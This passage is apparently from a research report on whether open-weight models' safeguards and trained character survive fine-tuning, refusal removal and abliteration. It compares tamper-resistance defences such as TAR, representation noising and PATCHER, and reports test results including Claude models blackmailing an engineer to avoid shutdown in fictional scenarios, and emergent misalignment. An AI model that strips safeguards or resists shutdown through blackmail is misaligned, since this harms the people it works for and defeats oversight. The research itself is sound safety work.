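| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.41 |
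| Qwen, 32 billion | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.60 |

The gap widened with model size in both families, though not at every step. It also widened in the other subjects, growing between the smallest and largest Llama models from 0.21 to 0.59 in chemistry and from 0.20 to 0.51 in computer security.

The gap widened with model size for different reasons in the Llama and Qwen families. The smallest and largest Llama models both refused nearly everything at first, so almost all of the widening came from how they behaved after their refusals were removed. The largest then had about 1.5 times the accuracy of the smallest and 1.4 times the compliance, which together doubled its effective dangerous capability from 0.33 to 0.68. The small Qwen models had weak refusals to begin with. The gap grew by 0.57 between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion models,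 and more than half of that growth came from the larger model refusing more before its refusals were removed. That part of the gap reflects better safety training and does not give an attacker any more capability.

The figure after removal is therefore a better guide to danger than the gap. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one only because it complied with 18 per cent of the harmful requests before removal. More recently, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its safety gap on those tasks would be close to zero, since there were no refusals to remove.

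Dombrowski and colleagues note that they studied only two model families, both with fairly ordinary safeguards. Size made it harder to remove the refusals from the 405-billion-parameter model, but not impossible. The model was too big for their usual method, so they fine-tuned a compressed version on one machine with eight high-end processors. They did not manage to make a good version without refusals by direct editing.

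### What a multiple-choice test cannot show

Effective dangerous capability is a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance, which are measured on different questions. Multiplying them assumes that the model is as accurate on harmful requests as on harmless ones, so a score of 0.68 does not mean that it gives dangerous and correct help 68 per cent of the time. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is too high if models do worse on harmful requests.

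Guessing also inflates the figure. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied fully would score about 0.25. Adjusting for guesses lowers the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 57 to about 43 per cent and the largest one's from 85 to 80 per cent. Knowledge therefore increases more steeply with model size than the raw scores indicate.

The compliance rate may partly measure ability as well. Hossain and colleagues used the same automated rater and say it gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, which larger models are better at writing. This might help explain why the smallest Qwen model appeared to comply less after training on harmful examples, since that training also made its answers to harmless questions worse.

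More importantly, picking the right answer from four is much easier than helping someone carry out an attack. A person attempting dangerous laboratory work would need a model to plan a long series of steps, notice what the person had left out and work out why something failed. Multiple-choice questions don't test these abilities. They can also fail to detect damage to the model. Models whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning typically lost 10 to 30 percentage points in answer quality on harmless trivia, while their multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

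The measure also has no baseline for what people can already find elsewhere, so it can't measure uplift. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a benchmark whose developers tried to supply one. They ran equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded the model's answer on what it added. A correct answer that anyone could have found online would score near zero there but count in full towards the safety gap.

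The figure could be too low for some kinds of misuse. A user can ask again after a poor answer or give the model a search engine. A test of facts about computer security also does not measure what a model can do when it writes and runs programs. The study did not test persuasion, where the danger depends much less on specialist knowledge.

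## Experiments on training that resists tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model against harmful fine-tuning. Before release, the developer repeatedly attacks copies of the model and adjusts the original so that the attacks achieve less. Researchers who build these defences have reported large gains, but other researchers have mostly found much smaller ones.

### How TAR works

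*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The method is meant to resist an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the weights). It isn't meant to stop anyone who could use a large share of the computation that went into pretraining.

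The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering, and then trains it in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how the altered copy behaves and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer then discards the copy, and the next simulated attack starts from the adjusted weights. The main experiments repeated the outer loop 750 times.

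The training looks for weights that make this total as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[F(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

- θ is the full set of the model's weights.
- attack(θ) is the set of weights a simulated attacker ends up with after fine-tuning θ.
- F is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard survives in the attacked copy and high when it doesn't.
- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
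- R is the retain loss, which rises as the model loses ordinary ability.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

The retain loss has two parts of its own:

R(θ) = E[L(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²]

Here x is a piece of ordinary text, and E is now the average over such pieces. L is the model's error in predicting x, h is the network's internal activity as it processes x, and θ₀ denotes the weights before the outer loop began. The second part therefore penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently from before.

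For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1. In an invented example, one set of model weights gives F = 0.9 and R = 1.0, a total loss of 4 × 0.9 + 1.0 = 4.6, and another gives F = 0.5 and R = 1.8, a total of 3.8. Training favours the second set because its total is lower, even though it is worse at ordinary tasks.

It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how changing the starting weights would alter the outcome of a 64-step attack, so TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights. The developer works out which adjustment would improve the attacked copy and applies it to the original, assuming the attack would still move the weights in about the same way.

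The choice of the loss F makes a big difference. In earlier work on self-destructing models, Henderson and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues used that aim, the error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back, so the attack still worked. They did better by maximising entropy, which means training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words. The attack then failed throughout. To protect refusals, they used a different loss, which is low when the attacked copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

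### Representation noising

A developer can also try to destroy the information that a fine-tuner would build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training leaves a model's harmful representations in place. A representation is the pattern of activity that a piece of text produces inside the network. If the patterns for harmful text still carry useful information, a fine-tuner can quickly put them back to work. Rosati and colleagues therefore train the model to turn those patterns into random noise, by minimising this loss:

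stability + α · noise − β · harm

"Stability" is the model's error on harmless text, and "noise" measures how far the patterns for harmful text are from random noise. "Harm" is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training increases it. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

The method was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a classifier that scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the untreated model scored between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the attack's settings, and the treated model scored 0.12 or 0.13. A model given an extra round of ordinary safety training instead scored 0.74 to 0.76, no better than the untreated model.

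Without the noise term, the defence failed. Training changed mainly the last layers of the network, and the strongest attacks raised the score to 0.77. The defence also failed when Rosati and colleagues applied the full method but kept the first ten layers fixed. They conclude that a defence has to reach deep into the network, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary refusals are shallow.

Some of the protection extended to kinds of harm that the defence had not trained on. When Rosati and colleagues held back categories such as crime and privacy and then attacked with them, the treated model scored no more than 0.14. But these examples came from BeaverTails, the same collection used to build the defence. Stronger attacks could break the defence, and so could harmful questions from a different collection. The second weakness is a serious limit because a defender will rarely know which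 examples an attacker will use.

One of their controls also raises doubts about the score. A network that started with random weights scored between 0.82 and 0.86 after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples. The classifier evidently gives high scores to text that resembles a harmful answer, whether or not the answer would help anyone.

### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues' main claim was about the model's knowledge rather than its refusals. They wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to score no better than chance (25 per cent) on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test used for the safety-gap figures. They attacked the model in 26 ways for biology and 24 ways for each of the other subjects, usually for 500 steps.

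| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Best other method, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR's result for refusals was much weaker, though it bears more directly on durable values than the other result. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the model trained with TAR and 72.5 per cent against the model with ordinary refusal training.

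Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR's protection varied when an attack differed from the simulated ones. They expected later work to fix this easily.

### What other researchers found

By the end of 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues had retested both TAR and representation noising. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to the attacks, such as a different random seed or different training software, overturned conclusions from the original tests. A random seed only fixes chance details, such as the order of the training examples, so if a defence holds with one seed and fails with another, an attacker can keep trying seeds until one works.

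The gap between developers' and outsiders' results seems common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often claim that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences in outsiders' tests have withstood only several hundred.

Hossain and colleagues published the benchmark TamperBench in February 2026. Its five defended models were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' developers. The researchers tried 40 settings for each kind of attack, and TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on a demanding test of general ability, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

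They also built seven defences themselves on three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Four of the defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' general ability to below 0.10, and those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attacks.

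Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences they tuned. Such a defence might prevent accidental damage or help a provider that screens its customers' training data, but it would do little against someone who has the weights and a large set of harmful examples.

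TamperBench measured refusals, so it leaves open how well TAR holds back knowledge.

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each was designed around a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Enough training moves the model beyond the changes the defence was designed to handle.

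They then tested six of the fifteen defenses, not including TAR or representation noising, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each attack trained a model on 9,000 harmful examples in three passes, for a total of 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights), for a total of 72 runs on defended models. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and measured ability with 600 general questions.

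All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release, raising its harmfulness score by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. The defences also did little to delay the increase, since in most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, just as it did without a defence.

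The count of 72 out of 72 includes rises as small as 0.022, so it is less decisive than it sounds. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model's ability score at release was 0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defence. In other runs, harmfulness returned only as ability fell. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with a single set of harmful examples, and note that a defence that held for three passes might fail after more.

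The developer has to commit to a defence before release, and an attacker can then decide how long to train the model to remove it. Training three times as long takes about three times as much computing, which is a small obstacle at the prices Casper and colleagues estimate.

### Resisting new training and keeping knowledge hidden

SEAM is a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model's general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that both SEAM and TAR were vulnerable to methods that need few resources and no fine-tuning.

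TAR did offer some resistance to fine-tuning in the same study. Fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded on 50.4 per cent of harmful requests when TAR protected the model, compared with 75.8 per cent with representation noising and 76.6 per cent with no defence. So a defence can make a model harder to retrain without stopping it from disclosing information it already has.

TAR's tamper-resistance loss measures the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and no part of the objective covers other ways of getting an answer. Tamirisa and colleagues said they had not designed TAR to withstand prompt-based attacks.

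Making a model hard to train is a stronger safeguard if the model never learned detailed virology than if it learned a great deal and refuses to discuss it. Anyone who wants help from the first model has to find the missing material and train the model on it, so resistance to training is a real obstacle. The second model already has the knowledge, and further training is only one way to get at it. If that way is blocked, an attacker needs only as much effort as the easiest remaining way takes.

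Rosati and colleagues found signs that even harmful fine-tuning works mainly by drawing on information already in the model. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful questions from harmless ones, using only the model's internal activity. The classifier became no more accurate after a harmful fine-tuning attack, which suggests that the attack added no new information about harmfulness. The evidence is indirect, since recognising a harmful question is different from knowing how to answer it.

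Kuo and colleagues conclude that truly robust safety for open-weight models will require defences that remove harmful knowledge. Filtering the training data is one way to attempt this. TAR may have removed some knowledge of biology, though a low score on a multiple-choice test can't show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

### Scaling up the simulated attacks

Defenders can reply that the attacks simulated during training have been too short. TAR runs a new attack for every outer-loop adjustment, so lengthening the attacks soon takes too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) describes PATCHER, a method that needs less compute.

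PATCHER simulates one attack of 300 steps and records the total change it makes to the weights, written δ. The defender then keeps δ fixed for the next 1,000 steps of training and minimises

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L is the model's error in predicting safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the recorded attack, and the second trains it to be safe without one. The main experiments set α at 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. Each cycle consists of one simulated 300-step attack followed by 1,000 defence steps, and the cycle runs 15 times. This requires 4,500 simulated attack steps, whereas simulating a new attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would have required 4.5 million.

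A mathematical argument in the paper supports using longer simulations. The defender would like to make the adjustment that best protects against the real attack but can only estimate it from the simulated one. For small learning rates, the relative error in this estimate is at most about

η · [M₁ · t + M₂ · G · (t − s)]

where t is the number of steps the real attacker takes and s, which is no larger than t, is the number in the simulation. The learning rate is η. M₁ and M₂ limit how quickly the slopes of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits how steep the attacker's loss can be compared with the defender's. A longer simulation shrinks the second part, which disappears when s equals t. The first part keeps growing with t, however, and the attacker chooses t. The formula therefore gives a reason to simulate longer attacks without promising protection against an attacker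 who trains indefinitely.

The main tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attack lasted 2,000 steps and mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 18.2 per cent of requests in one standard set, compared with 56.0 per cent for a model with plain safety training. On two other sets, the rates were 18.1 per cent compared with 38.8 per cent, and 26.5 per cent compared with 58.6 per cent. Simulating an attack of 300 steps therefore gave considerable protection against one more than six times as long.

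Plain safety training came second to PATCHER on all three sets, ahead of three earlier defences. TAR did worst, and the model trained with it gave harmful answers to 91.2 per cent of the requests in the first set. This result is hard to reconcile with Kuo and colleagues' finding that TAR helped, and it suggests that such results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers set up the defence.

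PATCHER's protection weakened when the attacker used different examples or larger datasets. With harmful examples from a second collection, the figure for the first set of requests rose to 37.1 per cent. With a third collection it reached 71.4 per cent, not far below the 76.1 per cent for plain safety training. Extending the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but further increases helped less, so longer simulations alone may not close the gap.

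PATCHER also gave some protection against attacks that use only prompts. Three such attacks succeeded 15.0, 1.5 and 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5, 12.0 and 95.5 per cent after plain safety training. This partly addresses the problem Kuo and colleagues raised, since it suggests that preparing a model for changes to its weights can also make it less likely to reveal what it has learned. These results come from PATCHER's developers, mostly from tests on a small model, and earlier defences also looked strong at this stage.

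### What the defences cost ordinary users

Some tamper-resistant models score noticeably lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and reasoning before anyone attacks them. The tests differ from study to study, so only the two scores within each row of the table are comparable.

| Defence and model | Undefended | Defended | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (biology version), Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 54.7% | Tamirisa and colleagues |
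| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 45% | 18% | Hossain and colleagues |
| TAR, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.0% | 47.4% | Kuo and colleagues |
| SEAM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.0% | 63.0% | Kuo and colleagues |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | 66.4% | 42.5% | Zloczower and colleagues |
| Representation noising, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46% | 45% | Rosati and colleagues |

A developer would struggle to justify the accuracy a model loses under TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.6 percentage points across three restricted subjects, but they left out test questions related to the subject being restricted, so the figure excludes what a legitimate biologist would lose from the biology version. TAR also made Kuo and colleagues' model refuse more harmless requests, though the rate rose only from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent.

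Many people download open models to fine-tune them, so a defence that blocked all further training would remove much of the reason for releasing the weights. After training on five harmless writing tasks, models treated with representation noising scored almost the same as untreated ones. A model defended with PATCHER could also still improve at mathematics through fine-tuning, but building the defence took 2.25 hours of processor time, compared with one hour for plain safety training. A version that runs the attack and defence side by side took 1.55 hours but needed about twice the memory.

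Legitimate fine-tuning can weaken a defence too. Rosati and colleagues trained their protected model on each of the five harmless tasks and then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples. For one of the tasks, the model's harmfulness score after the attack was 0.27, compared with 0.08 when they attacked it without the harmless training. Someone who adapts a protected model for ordinary work and shares the result could therefore unknowingly make it easier for the next person to attack.

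## Experiments on whether trained character survives harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals, but a broad character might last longer. In the most direct test, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model towards good character and then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. The character training did a lot to stop misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but much less to stop the bad advice itself. The second result matters more for misuse, because a person who fine-tunes a model to misuse it mainly wants the behaviour they are training.

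### How OpenAI trained for character

Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness and attention to what could go wrong. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good response. One kind of medical conversation tests whether a model helps someone come off a medication safely.

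They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Conversations that rewarded the traits made up 5 per cent of the data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing on the standard mixture alone.

On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It matched or beat the comparison model in science, mathematics and programming, so this training avoided the loss of ability that many tamper-resistant defences cause.

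The improvement depended on what the training rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, that model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9 per cent of the time and the comparison model 13.2 per cent. But on questions that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher in 19 of 20 tests, so the training had also changed how it answered. The earlier experiments on removing refusals may therefore not show how long all of the gains would last.

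### Prompts that work against the character

Prompting is the mildest way to work against a model's character because it doesn't change the weights. Jagadeesh and colleagues put a persona description before each conversation and averaged the models' scores over five tests of health and mental-health advice.

| Persona in the prompt | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
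| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad adviser prompt lowered the comparison model's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The careful adviser prompt raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. Both models had the same amount of reinforcement learning, so this is good evidence that the traits themselves helped.

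Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) also tested character with prompts in *Open Character Training*. They published the first open implementation of character training, which AI companies use but do not fully describe. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, such as humorous, loving or sarcastic, and trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to fit each persona's statements. Each model learned first from a larger model playing the persona, and then from 12,000 transcripts in which it described its own character or talked with itself.

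To test how deep the personas went, Maiya and colleagues added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They then used a separate classifier to identify the persona from each answer. On average across the three models, the trained personas were easier to recognise than personas created by a standing instruction or by adjusting the network's internal activity as it ran.

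In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 at recognising the persona, where 1 is perfect. When the model had only the first stage of training, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84.

Neither test involved further training, so they provide little evidence about whether character would survive fine-tuning by someone who has the weights. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that it would. All three models already had a default character from their developers, and Maiya and colleagues replaced it with a fairly small amount of fine-tuning. Before this training, the average correlation between the models' preferences among about 150 traits was 0.44. After all three had learned the loving persona, it was 0.87, so much of what had distinguished them was gone. The method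 also worked for a persona that hides malice behind helpful-sounding advice.

### Further training with no harmful aim

Even the training that developers themselves do after teaching a model values can undo some of that teaching. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for ways to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

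Training on examples of a model declining temptations similar to those in the test lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3 per cent. In another experiment, the training material was stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. This material reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although it was not written around the blackmail tests. The results suggest that broad lessons about character can carry over to new situations better than narrow examples of the right action.

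Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the gains would last through reinforcement learning. They applied it to four versions of one of Anthropic's smaller models, three of which had already been trained on the constitution documents. The benefits of the documents lasted, and combining both kinds of training made the final models better.

However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the character training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training encouraged it. In separate work on automating alignment research, Anthropic says it did not test whether improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

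In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried later training unrelated to values. They had reason to expect values taught in pretraining to last, because further training tends to move a model back towards what it learned then.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, equal to about 1 per cent of the pretraining text. They then gave the models questions that each offered an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. The model trained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained on ordinary text. On questions about situations that the documents didn't cover, the figures were 6 and 40 per cent.

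Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the figure from 45 to 31 per cent. Adding the good examples only near the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout, which would make the method easier to adopt. The added documents lowered the models' average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The model trained on the added documents kept its advantage after ordinary post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained without those documents. Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates of misaligned choices changed little.

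This was a lot of training, but none of it opposed the values. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning removed trained compassion entirely. The two studies used different values and training methods, so they can't establish which result is more typical.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

In their harmful fine-tuning experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers and measured how far their scores fell on five tests. HealthBench grades answers to health questions using criteria written by doctors, and HealthBench Professional uses conversations with clinicians. The other three tests cover conduct outside health, including how well a model follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

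| Test | Fall without trait training | Fall with trait training | Share of the fall avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 | 11% |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 | 78% |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 | 85% |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 | 41% |

Learning to give bad medical advice also made the model without trait training behave worse in other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The trait-trained model largely avoided this effect, but its character did much less to limit the bad medical advice itself. Its scores on the three broader tests fell by 0.26 less on average than the other model's, while its health scores fell by only 0.07 less.

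This would help a hospital that accidentally fine-tuned a model on flawed records, since the damage would mostly stay in one subject. It offers less protection against someone who deliberately fine-tunes a model to help with cyber attacks. That person would have little reason to care whether the model remained honest about history or fair to job applicants. They might even prefer that its other good traits survived, because a generally deceptive model could mislead them too.

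Fine-tuning on bad medical advice is also an imperfect test of resistance to misuse. It taught the model to give wrong or unsafe answers to ordinary questions, which a trained habit of truthfulness works against. An attacker usually wants correct answers to harmful questions, and truthfulness does not stop a model from giving those. Any resistance would have to come from traits such as concern for human safety, which Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test separately under harmful fine-tuning.

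The cause of the resistance is also uncertain. In this experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the trait-trained model with a model from before any reinforcement learning, instead of their usual comparison model, which had received standard reinforcement learning. The two models therefore differed both in trait training and in whether they had received any reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning might make some good behaviour harder to remove, whatever the rewards were for. Fine-tuning the usual comparison model on the same bad advice would have helped separate the two explanations.

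The paper does not report how many harmful examples the fine-tuning used or how long it lasted. These details matter because several of the tamper-resistant defences appeared effective against short attacks but failed against longer ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues call for tests with longer fine-tuning and a wider range of models.

Tice and colleagues ran a similar test and got a different result. They fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned after each kind of training, and none did consistently better than the others. After the financial training, the model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI systems recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Tice and colleagues conclude that their pretraining gave no meaningful resistance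 to narrow harmful fine-tuning.

The two studies used different models, amounts of training and scoring methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. Reinforcement learning could also explain it, because none of Tice and colleagues' models had any, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a model that had received a lot of it with one that had received none. Both results would make sense if reinforcement learning in general makes behaviour harder to change, in which case the choice of traits may matter little. They would also make sense if rewarding models for good conduct has a more lasting effect than having them read about it. Of these two explanations, only the second would give developers a reason to add trait training for the sake of durability.

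Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a model may learn many personas in pretraining, that a little fine-tuning may bring one out superficially, and that reinforcement learning may then entrench it. They warn that the same process could entrench a harmful persona.

### Protection that needs the fine-tuner's help

Some methods reduce the trained behaviour itself, but only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses them. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt that encourages the unwanted trait to each training example. Preventative steering pushes the network's internal activity towards the trait during training. Researchers remove the prompt or the push after training, and the model has usually picked up less of the trait than it would have otherwise.

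Grant and colleagues trained the model on conversations full of cruel and manipulative answers. An automated judge then scored its answers to new questions from 0 to 100 for "evil". The model scored 91.7 without a defence, 31.6 with inoculation prompting and 33.3 with preventative steering. Stronger versions of both defences blocked the trait almost completely, but they also stopped the model from learning to write in capital letters, a harmless habit in the same examples.

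A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use either method, even if some customers had bad intentions, because the company controls the training. Someone with a private copy of the weights could leave the protection out.

### What a determined adversary would add

The table ranks the pressures by how seriously they are likely to threaten a model's character, starting with the mildest. The order is a judgement, because no study applied all the pressures to the same model.

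| Pressure | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training that rewards good conduct | Kutasov and colleagues | The gains lasted |
| Prompts against the character | Maiya and colleagues; Jagadeesh and colleagues | Trained character held up better than the alternatives |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary material | Tice and colleagues; *Helpfulness Hurts* | The gains lasted in the first study but not the second |
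| Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice | Jagadeesh and colleagues; Tice and colleagues | Less spread of misbehaviour in the first study, no meaningful resistance in the second |
| Fine-tuning by a determined adversary | None of these studies | Unknown |

The bad-advice experiments test a much weaker attack than a determined adversary could mount. The researchers were studying how misbehaviour spreads, so they did not need to find the training that would best overcome a model's character. An adversary would train the model on examples of the help they wanted and keep adjusting the attack until it worked or the budget ran out.

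Hossain and colleagues came closer to this when they attacked refusals and tamper-resistant defences, but none of the character studies did anything similar. The character studies also did not measure whether a model with a trained character would give competent help with a biological or cyber attack after someone fine-tuned it to do so.

A useful experiment would start with two copies of one open model. One would receive reinforcement learning that rewarded good character, and the other would receive the same amount of standard reinforcement learning. Researchers would then fine-tune both until they complied with harmful requests, and compare how much fine-tuning each needed and how good its help with those requests was. If the character-trained model needed 100 times as much fine-tuning, character training would make the attack much more expensive. If it needed only twice as much, an attack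 that cost $50 on the standard model would cost about $100 on the character-trained one, which would stop very few people.

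## Experiments on whether stripping values costs a model its usefulness

Durable values could reduce misuse even after an attacker removes them, if values and abilities depend on the same parts of the network and removing the values damages the abilities.

For this to work, stripping has to make the model worse at the tasks the attacker needs, and repairing the damage has to cost more than the attacker can spend. The damage is easiest to compare across tests as a share of the original score:

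loss = (score before − score after) / score before

A model that falls from 80 to 60 per cent has lost a quarter of its ability by this measure.

Stripping a model's values might also damage its abilities if the two are linked, whether by accident in ordinary training or deliberately by a developer. Accidental links seem to be weak in the models that researchers have stripped, while deliberate links have looked much stronger, though mostly in tests by the people who built them.

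### Knowledge and reasoning after stripping

Stripped models keep nearly all of their knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, before and after an edit that suppresses refusals. Four of the six scored slightly higher after the edit. The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, which fell from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent. The same model scored 74.8 per cent after a random edit of the same kind, so refusal and knowledge may be slightly linked, but a difference of two points on 1,000 questions could also be partly chance.

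*What does abliteration actually cost*, an online post, reports test scores for a version of Qwen3.5-27B that had been abliterated, the hobbyists' term for having its refusals edited out. The model's score fell only from 84.4 to 83.8 per cent on general knowledge, but from 40.3 to 34.5 per cent on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The second drop may come from the question format rather than lost knowledge, because according to *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, simple tricks can get two-thirds of such questions right without looking at the question.

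Tests that need reasoning show somewhat larger losses. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) describe a family of helpful-only models they trained from popular open-weight ones. The table shows four of the Qwen3 models before and after this training.

| Parameters | Harmful requests refused | Following instructions | Graduate-level questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 84% → 0% | 71.1% → 68.6% | 57.6% → 51.5% | 75.0% → 63.3% |
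| 14 billion | 86% → 0% | 73.2% → 69.9% | 60.3% → 59.1% | 81.6% → 81.3% |
| 32 billion | 89% → 0% | 70.9% → 70.0% | 66.9% → 62.6% | 87.1% → 80.1% |
| 235 billion | 96% → 0% | 74.6% → 76.0% | 76.5% → 71.8% | 94.2% → 93.8% |

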